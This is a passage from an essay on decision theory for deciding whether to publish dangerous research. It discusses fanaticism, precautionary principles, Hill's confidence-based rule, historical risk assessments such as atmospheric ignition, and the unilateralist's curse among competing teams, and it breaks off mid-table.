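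Nordhaus seems to be right that the infinite result needs special assumptions. But his data don't settle how bad a global catastrophe could be, because a country in crisis can trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, which would be impossible if every country were in crisis at once. Weitzman's problem also remains in its finite version, since the answer can still depend heavily on where the cap is set.

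Nordhaus also argues that the dismal theorem describes how bad the future might be, but that a decision depends only on what the decision-maker can change. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, their size is irrelevant to policy. Likewise, a research team deciding whether to publish needs to know only the tail of the harm that publication would add.

If the team counts only people now alive, the threshold never reaches zero. Even if every misuse of the laboratory's original vaccine model killed all 8 billion people, H would be 16 million expected deaths. With a benefit of 50 lives, the threshold would be 1 in 320,000.

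### Fanaticism

This limit disappears if the team also counts future people, who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Nobody knows how many there could be. As severity grows without bound, B/H approaches zero, and any hazard probability above zero rules out publication, however many lives the result would save.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *fanaticism*. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the view that a chance of a large enough gain, however tiny the chance, is always better than a guaranteed modest gain. Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* also considers versions of the problem with bad outcomes, which matter most for dangerous research.

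#### Accepting it

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks rejecting it is worse. One of his arguments proceeds by small steps. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% seems better than saving one life for certain. Reducing the probability by another millionth of its value seems worthwhile if the number of lives increases enough, and so on. After about 21 million steps, the probability of saving anyone is less than one in a billion. If every step was an improvement, the last gamble must be better than saving one life for certain. As the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper explains, people who reject this conclusion must sometimes refuse to give up a tiny amount of certainty for a very large increase in the payoff, or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse.

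Wilkinson admits that fanaticism is counterintuitive, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. A researcher who feels that a 1% hazard is "basically zero" may be making the same mistake.

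The problem with accepting fanaticism is that it then determines every decision. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that it would compel people to look constantly for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value, since nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is impossible. A laboratory that reasoned this way would give little weight to its estimates of ordinary deaths and benefits.

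#### Bounding the value of outcomes

A team can avoid fanaticism by capping the loss it assigns to any outcome. For example, it could count a loss of L deaths as L / (1 + L / 1 billion), which is close to L for small disasters but never exceeds 1 billion. The threshold then can't fall below a fixed level, however large the disaster.

But this makes choices depend strangely on scale. Suppose the team must choose between 1,000 certain deaths and a 1% chance of 200,000 deaths. The gamble has 2,000 expected deaths, so the team prefers the certain loss. If both losses are 30,000 times larger, the choice is between 30 million certain deaths and a 1% chance of 6 billion. The gamble is still twice as bad in expected deaths, but under the formula it counts as about 9 million deaths and the certain loss as 29 million, so the team would now choose the gamble and risk killing most of humanity.

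Wilkinson also objects that rejecting fanaticism can make a decision depend on remote events it doesn't affect. If the bound applies to the total value of the world throughout history, the laboratory might need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt before deciding whether to publish.

#### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

Monton (2019), in *How to avoid maximising expected utility*, proposes ignoring probabilities that are small enough. According to Wilkinson, Monton argues that the usual case for maximising expected value relies on good and bad luck averaging out over the long run. But a person lives only once, he says, and makes too few decisions to expect ever to win a one-in-a-billion gamble.

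Wilkinson replies that this is much less persuasive for moral decisions, because the state of the world depends on the choices of many people. This reply is especially strong for publication decisions. If 10,000 laboratories each ignored a separate 0.9-in-a-million risk of causing a pandemic because it was below a one-in-a-million cut-off, their combined risk would be almost 1%.

Whether a risk falls below a cut-off also depends on how the team describes it, which is one of four objections Barrington (2022) raises in *Deontological decision theory*. A one-in-200,000 chance of a pandemic within ten years exceeds a cut-off of one in a million. But if the team considers each year separately, the average chance is one in two million, and the team could ignore the risk in all ten years. Barrington also objects that people who use a cut-off would treat all risks below it alike, even if some were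 much less likely or had much worse outcomes than others.

More sophisticated cut-offs may not help. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either back to similarly fanatical choices or to circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Letting the cut-off vary with the context doesn't avoid the dilemma.

A more modest defence of cut-offs is that people rarely know what the tiny probabilities are. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence about very improbable outcomes usually can't support a definite number, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round the probability down to zero. Rounding down is sensible when a danger is purely speculative. But if a team can't tell one in a million from one in a thousand, it could hide a risk well above the team's threshold.

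In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) defends a position between these views. He thinks rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite. If he is right, two careful laboratories could agree on every number and still reasonably disagree about whether to publish.

### Catastrophes that publication might prevent

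The fanatical argument against publication can also be made in favor of it, because the withheld result might have prevented a catastrophe, for instance by speeding up a vaccine against an even worse pandemic. If a tiny chance of causing extinction is enough to forbid publication, a tiny chance of preventing it should be enough to require publication.

Suppose that publishing the vaccine model would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, whether or not the model is hazardous. If it is hazardous, publishing would also raise that chance by 0.2 percentage points, as in the original example. When the loss from extinction is large enough to make the 50 lives saved in ordinary ways negligible, its size cancels out, because it multiplies both changes in probability. The break-even probability that the model is hazardous is then one in a million divided by 0.2%, or 0.05%, however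 many future people the laboratory counts.

A team can't decide whether to withhold research just by pointing out that extinction would be immeasurably bad. It has to compare the small probability that publishing causes a catastrophe with the small probability that publishing prevents one, and it may not know which is larger. It should also look equally hard for both kinds of outcome. Every model will fail if a biosecurity reviewer lists only ways to misuse it, and pass if a developer lists only the diseases it might cure.

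### Why very low estimates are seldom credible

When the threshold is very low, a team that wants to publish has to claim that the hazard probability is lower still. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such claims are often much less reassuring than they seem. An expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic could be wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

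P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that the calculated risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 1 billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind the calculation is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Refining the calculation until it gives 1 in 1 trillion would therefore make almost no difference.

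A second argument can help much more if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If each of two independent arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The possibility of error then adds only one in ten billion to the estimated risk. In practice, two arguments by the same team often share data and assumptions, so the improvement is smaller.

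The same reasoning can reverse a publication decision. In the vaccine example, the threshold was 0.025% when the worst outcome was 100 million deaths. Suppose the laboratory's safety analysis puts the probability of a hazard at 0.001%, well below the threshold, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, in which case the probability is 5%. The overall probability is then about 0.051%, twice the threshold, so the laboratory should withhold the model or find a safer way to release it.

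The risk if a safety argument is flawed is usually a guess. A flawed argument doesn't show that something is dangerous, and for many speculative dangers this risk should be very small. But a team that claims a one-in-a-billion risk overall is also implicitly claiming to know what the risk would be if its argument were flawed.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists faced this problem in 1942, when Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this wouldn't happen, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945.

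Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if it produces more energy than the hot air loses as radiation. They found that the losses were always larger, even with extravagant assumptions about how easily nitrogen reacts. But the margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at its narrowest the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Reaching that temperature would have required much larger bombs than any then planned, and they thought another form of energy loss would add to the margin. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

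The report gives a margin of safety but no probability. The best-known probability comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop the work if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculations gave a slightly lower figure. Bethe later rejected this account and insisted that the reaction was impossible, so it is unclear whether anyone used the limit.

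A three-in-a-million limit on the chance of killing everyone would have been very loose. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so it would have allowed about 6,900 expected deaths, without counting future generations. It would also have been hard to show that the project met the limit. If the safety argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have had to be below 0.3%.

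American weapons scientists made a serious error about fusion a few years later. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, they expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. This doesn't mean that the earlier ignition calculation was probably wrong, since its physics was much simpler and the scientists who did it had deliberately assumed the worst. But it shows that a 1 in 1,000 chance of error would have been optimistic for weapons calculations in general.

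### The limits accepted for particle colliders

A similar dispute arose over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that its collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything around it into more of the same. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Cosmic rays have also caused similar collisions in space for billions of years without visible disaster, and physicists used this to calculate upper limits on the risk.

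In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2004) argued that these limits were much less reassuring than some of the physicists had suggested. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz had put the risk at less than two in a hundred million. With 6 billion people alive, that still allowed up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit from Busza and colleagues allowed up to 60,000. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 people. These figures were upper limits, and the true risk may have been zero, but Kent was criticizing the claim that the limits alone were good enough.

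Kent calculated that, to be consistent with the rules for radiation, the risk of a global catastrophe would have to be no more than about one in a million billion per year, even without counting future generations. He thought there was a respectable case for an even lower limit.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's point makes such a standard very hard to meet. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below one in a thousand billion. Evidence from cosmic rays helps because it relies less on theory, but researchers who publish a new method rarely have a comparable natural record to draw on.

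Kent recommended that people agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment join the debate. A research team could follow this advice by writing down its threshold before estimating the hazard probability, and by asking someone outside the project to look for flaws in its argument.

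## How sure to be when the probability itself is unclear

A laboratory can write down its threshold in advance, as Kent recommended, and still not know whether a result exceeds it. Suppose the vaccine laboratory's best guess is that its model has a 1% chance of being hazardous, but any figure from 0.2% to 6% is defensible on the evidence. With a threshold of 2.5%, the laboratory would publish if it used its best guess but withhold if it used the top of the range.

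### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't accept a claim without making a value judgement. Evidence never proves a claim completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and the answer depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*. Rudner wondered how much certainty the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

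Scientists often avoid deciding how sure to be by using a customary standard. Many accept a result if it is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that a result at least as strong would turn up no more than one time in twenty if there were no real effect. Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is nothing sacred about such levels. The standard also limits how often researchers report uplift that doesn't exist, when the more serious mistake with a dangerous model is to miss real uplift, as a small trial easily can.

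The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject claims, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He argued that no single standard of proof could suit every decision a claim might affect, since a mistake would be more serious in some than in others. Rudner had already answered a simpler version of this objection by saying that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the claim that the probability is 1%. That isn't very convincing, because people can be 1% confident of something without having a further view about what the correct probability is. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument. But she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate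 their results.

Heather Douglas (not the Douglas who proposed the expected-value procedure) notes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that even philosophers who wanted only reason and evidence to justify claims couldn't exclude values completely. Her 2000 article on inductive risk discusses studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists had to decide whether borderline tissue samples showed tumours. A pathologist worried about missing a carcinogen might count more of these as tumours. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities make a similar choice when they decide whether a half-correct answer counts as a success, and that choice affects the probability they report.

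Jeffrey's reply is weaker still when a laboratory has to choose whether to publish, because the laboratory is making one decision rather than informing many unknown ones, and it knows roughly how bad each mistake would be. It could pass the decision to a government committee, but it would still have to judge when a suspicion was strong enough to report. If it published the model with an estimate of the danger and left readers to decide what to do, it would already have made the decision, because one of those readers might be an attacker.

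### Best guess or worst case

If the laboratory uses its best guess of 1%, publishing saves an expected 30 lives on balance, so it should publish. But an expected-value calculation needs the average of all the probabilities the laboratory takes seriously, which may not equal its best guess. If it thought 0.2%, 1% and 6% were equally plausible, the average would be 2.4%, and publishing would save an expected 2 lives on balance. The average can be well above the best guess when the range extends much further above that guess than below it.

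Many decision theorists think that even the average leaves something out. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, describes two urns of black and white balls. You have seen a million draws from one, half of them black, and you know nothing about the other. You might put the chance of drawing black at 50% for both. Someone who maximises expected value would then have to be indifferent between betting on one urn or the other, but many people would rather bet on the urn they have watched.

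Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed the best-known alternative in 1989. As Hill describes it, the decision-maker calculates each option's expected value at every probability in the range, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Publishing the vaccine model has an expected value of 46 lives if the hazard probability is 0.2% and minus 70 if it is 6%. Withholding has an expected value of 0 at every probability, so under this rule the laboratory should withhold.

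This worst-case rule can be too cautious, because only the top of the range affects the decision. If new evidence cut the best guess from 2% to 0.3% but left 6% just defensible, the laboratory would still have to withhold. The Hurwicz rule is a compromise that uses a weighted average of the best and worst expected values. In this example, the laboratory would publish only if it gave the worst case a weight below about 40%, but the evidence doesn't determine that weight.

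Another compromise, the smooth ambiguity model, assigns a probability to each possible hazard probability and then gives extra weight to the bad ones. Hill reports the common objection that anyone who can assign those probabilities can average them into a single hazard probability, so it is unclear why they shouldn't use that average. Someone using the model may also treat a 20% chance of a 50% chance of a prize differently from a 10% chance of the same prize.

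The laboratory may not need to settle this dispute if it can offer managed access. At a hazard probability of 1%, managed access saves 33 lives in expectation, slightly more than full publication. At 6%, it still saves 23, while full publication loses 70. Managed access is therefore the best of the three options under both the best guess and the worst case, and the choice of rule matters most when there is no good middle option.

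### Hill's rule: more confidence for higher stakes

Hill argues that the more important a decision is, the more confident people should be in a probability estimate before they rely on it.

To apply the rule, the laboratory first writes down several ranges for the hazard probability, each containing the one before it. It has little confidence in the narrowest range and a great deal in the widest. Hill calls this a *confidence ranking*.

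| Level of confidence | Range for the hazard probability | Value of publishing at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% exactly | +30 lives |
| Moderate | 0.5% to 2% | +10 lives |
| High | 0.2% to 6% | −70 lives |
| Very high | 0.05% to 20% | −350 lives |

Next, the laboratory decides how much confidence the stakes call for. Hill calls the function that matches decisions to levels of confidence the *cautiousness coefficient*. The laboratory then takes the range at that level and applies an ordinary decision rule to it. If it uses the worst-case rule, the value of an option is

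min EV(p), for all p in D

where EV(p) is the option's expected value at hazard probability p, and D is the range that the stakes call for. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule has the same form, but it uses one fixed range for every decision.

If the laboratory thinks a possible million deaths calls for high confidence, D runs from 0.2% to 6% and it should withhold. If moderate confidence is enough, D runs from 0.5% to 2% and it should publish. A researcher should therefore publish in full only if she is confident enough, given the stakes, that the hazard probability is below B/H.

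Severity therefore affects both the threshold and the confidence required. If the worst outcome were 10 million deaths instead of one million, the threshold would fall from 2.5% to 0.25%. The laboratory might also need very high confidence instead of high confidence, which would raise the top of its range from 6% to 20%. That estimate would be 80 times the new threshold for publication.

Hill's rule also differs from the others when benefit and harm shrink together. Suppose the laboratory has a minor model that would save half a life in expectation and could kill at most 10,000 people. If the model is hazardous, publishing it adds 20 expected deaths, so the threshold is again 2.5%. If the laboratory has the same beliefs about both models, it should publish both if it acts on its best guess, and withhold both under the fixed worst-case rule. Under Hill's rule, it could accept moderate confidence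 for the minor model and publish it, while withholding the major one.

Hill defends this dependence on stakes, which standard theories treat as a mistake, with the example of an urn that contains 100 balls, at least 10 of them black. A cautious person might pay no more than $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million if the next ball is black, but happily pay much more than 10 cents if the prize is $1. Hill argues that this isn't irrational, and that following his rule doesn't expose people to sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Critics also argue that non-standard rules cause trouble when people make several decisions in sequence. Hill accepts that this debate is unresolved but thinks the standard theory's failure to handle severe uncertainty is a worse problem.

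Requiring more confidence when the stakes are higher creates a loophole in publication decisions. A laboratory with 100 minor models could publish them one at a time on moderate confidence, although together they might carry as much benefit and risk as a major model it would have to withhold. The laboratory should therefore judge the stakes of the whole series of releases.

#### Separating the evidence from the caution

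Hill's rule separates beliefs from attitudes to uncertainty. He imagines Ann and Bob, who rank their beliefs by confidence in the same way and are both considering a $1 billion bet on the urn they know nothing about. Ann considers every possible chance of drawing black, from 0% to 100%. Bob is willing to rely on a belief he holds less confidently, that the chance is between 25% and 75%. They differ only in how much confidence they require for such a large bet.

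If Ann and Bob used the fixed worst-case rule and reported only their ranges, nobody could tell whether Bob knew more or was just less cautious. Under Hill's rule, experts supply the confidence ranking and policymakers set the cautiousness coefficient. This preserves much of the division of labour that Jeffrey wanted, without reducing the experts' knowledge to a single probability. A laboratory could divide the work the same way by asking its scientists for the ranges and letting an outside committee decide how much confidence to require when a million deaths are possible.

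The experts only have to compare how confident they are in different claims, without putting numbers on that confidence. For example, they might be surer that the probability is below 6% than that it is below 2%. Hill also suggests thinking of the ranges as the views of larger and larger groups of scientists, from a few leading ones to the whole field. A belief that everyone in the field shares deserves more confidence than one that only the leaders share.

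Climate scientists already report how confident they are in their probability estimates. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) uses the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's estimates of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The best estimate is 3°C. The panel has high confidence that the figure is likely to be between 2.5°C and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting* (Hill, 2019) notes that the US Defense Intelligence Agency also reports confidence in its assessments. A safety report on a model could do the same, rather than call the risk "low" without explaining whether that means improbable or poorly understood.

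Experts often know about different parts of the problem. A virologist may be confident about whether a vaccine model could help design a dangerous virus, but not about who would want to use it. *Confidence, aggregation and decision* (Hill, 2026) proposes a way to combine experts' beliefs that allows for each person knowing more about some issues than others.

The rule leaves open the hardest judgement, which is how much confidence to require when a million people might die. Hill also sets aside how evidence should determine confidence. A laboratory that wanted to publish could settle both questions in its own favour, so it should set the required confidence level and its threshold in advance.

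### Precautionary principles

Lawyers and regulators usually discuss the same problem in terms of the *precautionary principle*, which originated in Sweden and West Germany in the late 1960s. Clarke's *The Precautionary Principle and the Dual-Use Dilemma* reports at least 20 versions and divides them into three types. The weakest type includes the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread Statement also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Strong versions ignore benefits. Under a 1994 declaration on protecting the seas, "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety is enough to stop it if the worst case is sufficiently serious.

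In *A Precautionary Principle for Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2011), Kuhlau, Höglund and colleagues proposed a version of the precautionary principle for dangerous biology. It applies when there is "serious and credible concern" that legitimate biological materials, technology or knowledge threaten human health and security. The scientific community must then develop and follow precautionary measures that meet the concern. They treat this as a moral principle to apply flexibly, and they think its success depends partly on how credible the threat is and how clearly scientists know what to do about it.

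For the vaccine laboratory, whether the concern is credible depends largely on where the 6% comes from. It probably is if the figure comes from a small but careful trial, but it might not be if the figure was a colleague's casual suggestion. The principle doesn't give a probability at which concern becomes credible, and it doesn't necessarily require withholding, since managed access might count as an adequate measure.

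Clarke finds this version too vague to be useful and considers three readings of it. It might mean that serious risks need serious remedies, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that. It might forbid any research until scientists have met every concern, but then Kuhlau and colleagues would have to explain why no benefit could justify a risk. Or it might remind scientists to take misuse into account, though Clarke asks whether they need reminding.

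There is some evidence that they do, at least in AI. Many of the papers on cyberattack agents reviewed in *Recognition Without Mitigation* didn't acknowledge the dual-use problem. A principle that only made researchers consider dual use would change what many of them write, even if it added nothing to cost-benefit analysis. *New technologies, common sense and the paradoxical precautionary principle* (Clarke, 2009) argues that weak versions of the precautionary principle may be suitable for regulating new technologies but hardly differ from cost-benefit analysis.

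### Does precaution also forbid withholding?

The best-known objection to strong precaution is that it forbids everything. Clarke gives the example of a country short of energy. Nuclear power might cause an accident, fossil fuels would worsen climate change, and asking people to use less energy might cause unrest. Each option has a serious worst case and some doubt about its safety, so a strong precautionary principle rules out all of them. The vaccine laboratory has the same problem. Publishing might enable an epidemic, and withholding might leave people without a vaccine during one.

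Clarke argues that people rarely notice this contradiction because they apply the principle only to the danger they have in mind. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. By one estimate he cites, the switch caused about 350 extra road deaths in three months, more than the 266 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. Clarke also worries that the word "dilemma" makes people focus on two options when there may be more.

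Defenders of strong precaution often reply that it should apply only to risks above a certain level of likelihood or severity. Clarke answers that if the level is too high, the principle won't cover many of the risks that worried its supporters, and if it is too low, the contradictions return. When outcomes are very uncertain, there is usually no reliable way to find a level in between.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a more specific defence in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He recommends *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, but only under four conditions. Three come from John Rawls: decision-makers have little reliable information about probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and the alternatives have unacceptable possible outcomes. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic,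 so that people don't base policy on fantasies.

The vaccine laboratory only partly meets these conditions. A million deaths would be unacceptable, and the laboratory can't be sure of the probability, although it has a range. But withholding gives up 50 expected lives, which is hard to call a small loss. Managed access fits Gardiner's conditions better. Compared with full publication, it gives up at most about 11 expected lives anywhere in the range and removes 90% of the added harm.

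Clarke doesn't think that attempts like Gardiner's resolve the paradox. Still, the charge that precaution forbids everything applies mainly to principles for judging each option separately. Under a worst-case rule, the laboratory compares the options, so at least one is always permitted, and the rule doesn't always favour withholding. Suppose the laboratory isn't sure how many lives publication would save and could defend any number from 10 to 400. In the worst case, withholding would mean 400 deaths that publication would have prevented, and publishing would cause 120 expected deaths. The laboratory should then publish, even though it can't exclude a 6% chance that the model is hazardous.

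A worst-case rule is therefore only as impartial as the ranges people give it. If the laboratory treats the harm as uncertain but fixes the benefit at 50 lives, it has favoured withholding before it applies the rule.

### Who has to prove what

The *burden of proof* falls on whoever loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Each rule places it differently.

| Rule | What would justify publishing the vaccine model in full | Who carries the burden |
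|---|---|---|
| Expected value | An average hazard probability below 2.5% | Neither side |
| Worst case over a fixed range | Evidence that excludes every probability above 2.5% | The laboratory |
| Hill's rule with the worst-case test | Enough confidence, given the stakes, that the probability is below 2.5% | The laboratory, and more heavily as the stakes rise |
| Kuhlau and colleagues' principle | No serious and credible concern, or measures that meet it | Critics first, then scientists |
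| Wingspread Statement | Proof of safety once an activity raises a threat of harm | The laboratory |
| Strong precaution | The removal of even small doubts | The laboratory, which can almost never meet it |

The table assumes that the benefit is known. Hill also discusses a version of his rule in which one option beats another only if it is better at every probability in the range. At high confidence, this version doesn't settle the vaccine laboratory's decision, because publishing is better at 0.2% and withholding is better at 6%. The laboratory would then follow whichever option people treat as the default, and anyone who wants to depart from it needs better evidence. In most of science the default is publication. A committee that made withholding the default for a class of dangerous results could reverse many decisions without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

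The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. A laboratory has a reason to test its model if it has to show that the model is safe enough, but it may do better by not testing if critics have to show that the model is dangerous. The standard also has to be one that a test could meet. Hill points out that even a million draws from an urn strictly exclude only two chances of drawing black, 0% and 100%. AI developers who promise safeguards whenever they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability therefore need to state how confident they would have to be to rule it out.

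It would also be unreasonable to expect the laboratory to gather all the evidence itself. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) asks who is in a position to notice a risk and what they can do about it, since no one controls the whole path from research to misuse. The laboratory knows most about what its model can do, but intelligence agencies know more about who is trying to start an epidemic. Kuhlau and colleagues make policymakers and researchers jointly responsible for providing and seeking information about possible harm. A government that expects the laboratory to prove that attackers couldn't use its model should be willing to tell someone at the laboratory what those attackers can already do.

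## When several teams can publish the same result

So far, the vaccine laboratory has decided alone. Often, though, several teams work on the same problem and may find the same dangerous result within months of each other. If any one of them can make it public, each has a reason to be more cautious than it would be alone. But if another team will publish soon anyway, withholding achieves less, which seems to be a reason to be less cautious.

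### One mistaken team is enough

Suppose ten teams have each built the vaccine model, and all the evidence taken together puts the hazard probability at 5%. Publishing would then cost an expected 50 lives on balance, so every team should withhold. But each team sees only part of the evidence, and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the hazard probability is below the 2.5% threshold. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one team publishes is

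1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

To keep the chance of release at 5%, each team's chance of a mistake would have to be about 0.5%.

This is an example of the *unilateralist's curse*, a term from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In the paper's model, each of N teams estimates the value of publishing, with some random error, and publishes if its estimate is positive. If the true value is negative and each team has a probability p of wrongly estimating it as positive, the chance that at least one team publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the harm from publishing equals one standard deviation of the errors, a single team would publish about 16% of the time. With four teams, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%.

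The teams in this model want what is best for everyone, and their estimates are right on average. The result still gets published too often because the most optimistic team decides, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. The highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues also give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a few European rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

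The 40% figure holds only if the teams make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of release would be closer to 5%. Real teams share some data and methods, so the true figure is probably between 5% and 40%.

### Sharing evidence, raising the bar and voting

The most direct remedy is for the teams to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone publishes. In the example, they would then all see that the hazard probability is 5%. But the teams may not know about each other, and telling a rival about a dangerous result spreads it. People also often still disagree after discussing all the evidence.

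A team that can't consult the others can raise its own bar for publishing. Its decision matters only if every other team withholds, so it should ask what the result is likely to be worth if all the others have judged it too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best bar for a case in which the true values of results vary as much as the teams' errors. Each team should publish only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero when there are two teams, or one standard deviation above zero when there are four.

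When other teams really can publish the same result, raising the threshold for publication blocks few beneficial results. In the ten-team example, if the errors follow a normal distribution, each team can cut its chance of mistakenly publishing the harmful result from 5% to 0.5% by raising its threshold by about 0.9 standard deviations. If a different result were as beneficial as the first was harmful, each team would publish it 76% of the time instead of 95%, but at least one of the ten would almost certainly publish it. If a team is alone but believes it has nine rivals, however, 24% of such results would stay unpublished. A team therefore needs at least a rough idea of how many others could publish.

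The teams can also agree to let the group decide, even if some still think the group is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". The teams could follow existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote. If each of the ten teams had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that a majority would wrongly vote to publish would be about 3 in a million. A team that can't hold a vote could imagine the likely result and act on it. Scientists have sometimes decided collectively. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following February agreed on safety guidelines.

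It isn't obvious who should vote. A vote limited to teams that can publish the result is biased towards publication, because it leaves out people who thought the work too dangerous to start. It also leaves out everyone else the result might harm. On the other hand, a team that intends to publish however the vote goes has little claim to a vote that will bind the others.

### Vetoes and the case for acting alone

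A rule that requires everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. If a useful result needs approval from ten reviewers, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly blocking it, there is a 40% chance that it stays unpublished. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Davis applies it to censorship in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (2020), arguing that a reviewer who can block a post alone is as much a unilateralist as an author who publishes against everyone's advice. One reader replied that the reviewers could vote. If they can't, the remedy is for each of them to set a higher bar for blocking. In *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (2016), Armstrong advises people with a veto to do this by raising their estimates of the benefit.

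*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to discouraging independent action at all. It cites people who did great good by defying those around them, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. The essay argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. It accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for caution, but argues that the dangers are widely understood and that well-meaning people acting alone are a minor part of the problem.

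Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. But they suggest that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also think that the curse may have done some good by offsetting excessive deference to authority, and that scientists, who now win prizes for originality, may no longer need that correction.

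Armstrong accepts the model but thinks institutions often deal with the problem before it does much damage. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually send it on for development even if a computer program flags possible side effects, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for tail risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where society has fewer safeguards. A dangerous result that anyone can freely download faces hardly any later checks, so the malaria example fits it much less well than it fits an AI model that the developer can still withdraw.

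### When someone else will publish anyway

Researchers often defend publication by saying that another team would soon publish the same thing. In the break-even formula, a rival's release reduces the share of misuse due to the laboratory's publication, which was 20% in the vaccine example. Suppose a rival will release an equivalent model in a year, and the risk of misuse is the same in each of the next ten years. Withholding then prevents only one of the ten years of added harm. The share falls from 20% to 2%, H falls from 2,000 expected deaths to 200, and the threshold rises from 2.5% to 25%.

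That calculation leaves the benefit at 50 lives, although the rival's model would save lives too. If the benefit is also the same in each of the ten years, publishing a year earlier saves only 5 lives. The threshold is then 5 / 200, or 2.5%, the same as without the rival. The rival's effect on the threshold depends on how the benefit and the harm are distributed over time.

| Situation | Lives saved by publishing now | Added harm (H) | Break-even probability |
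|---|---|---|---|
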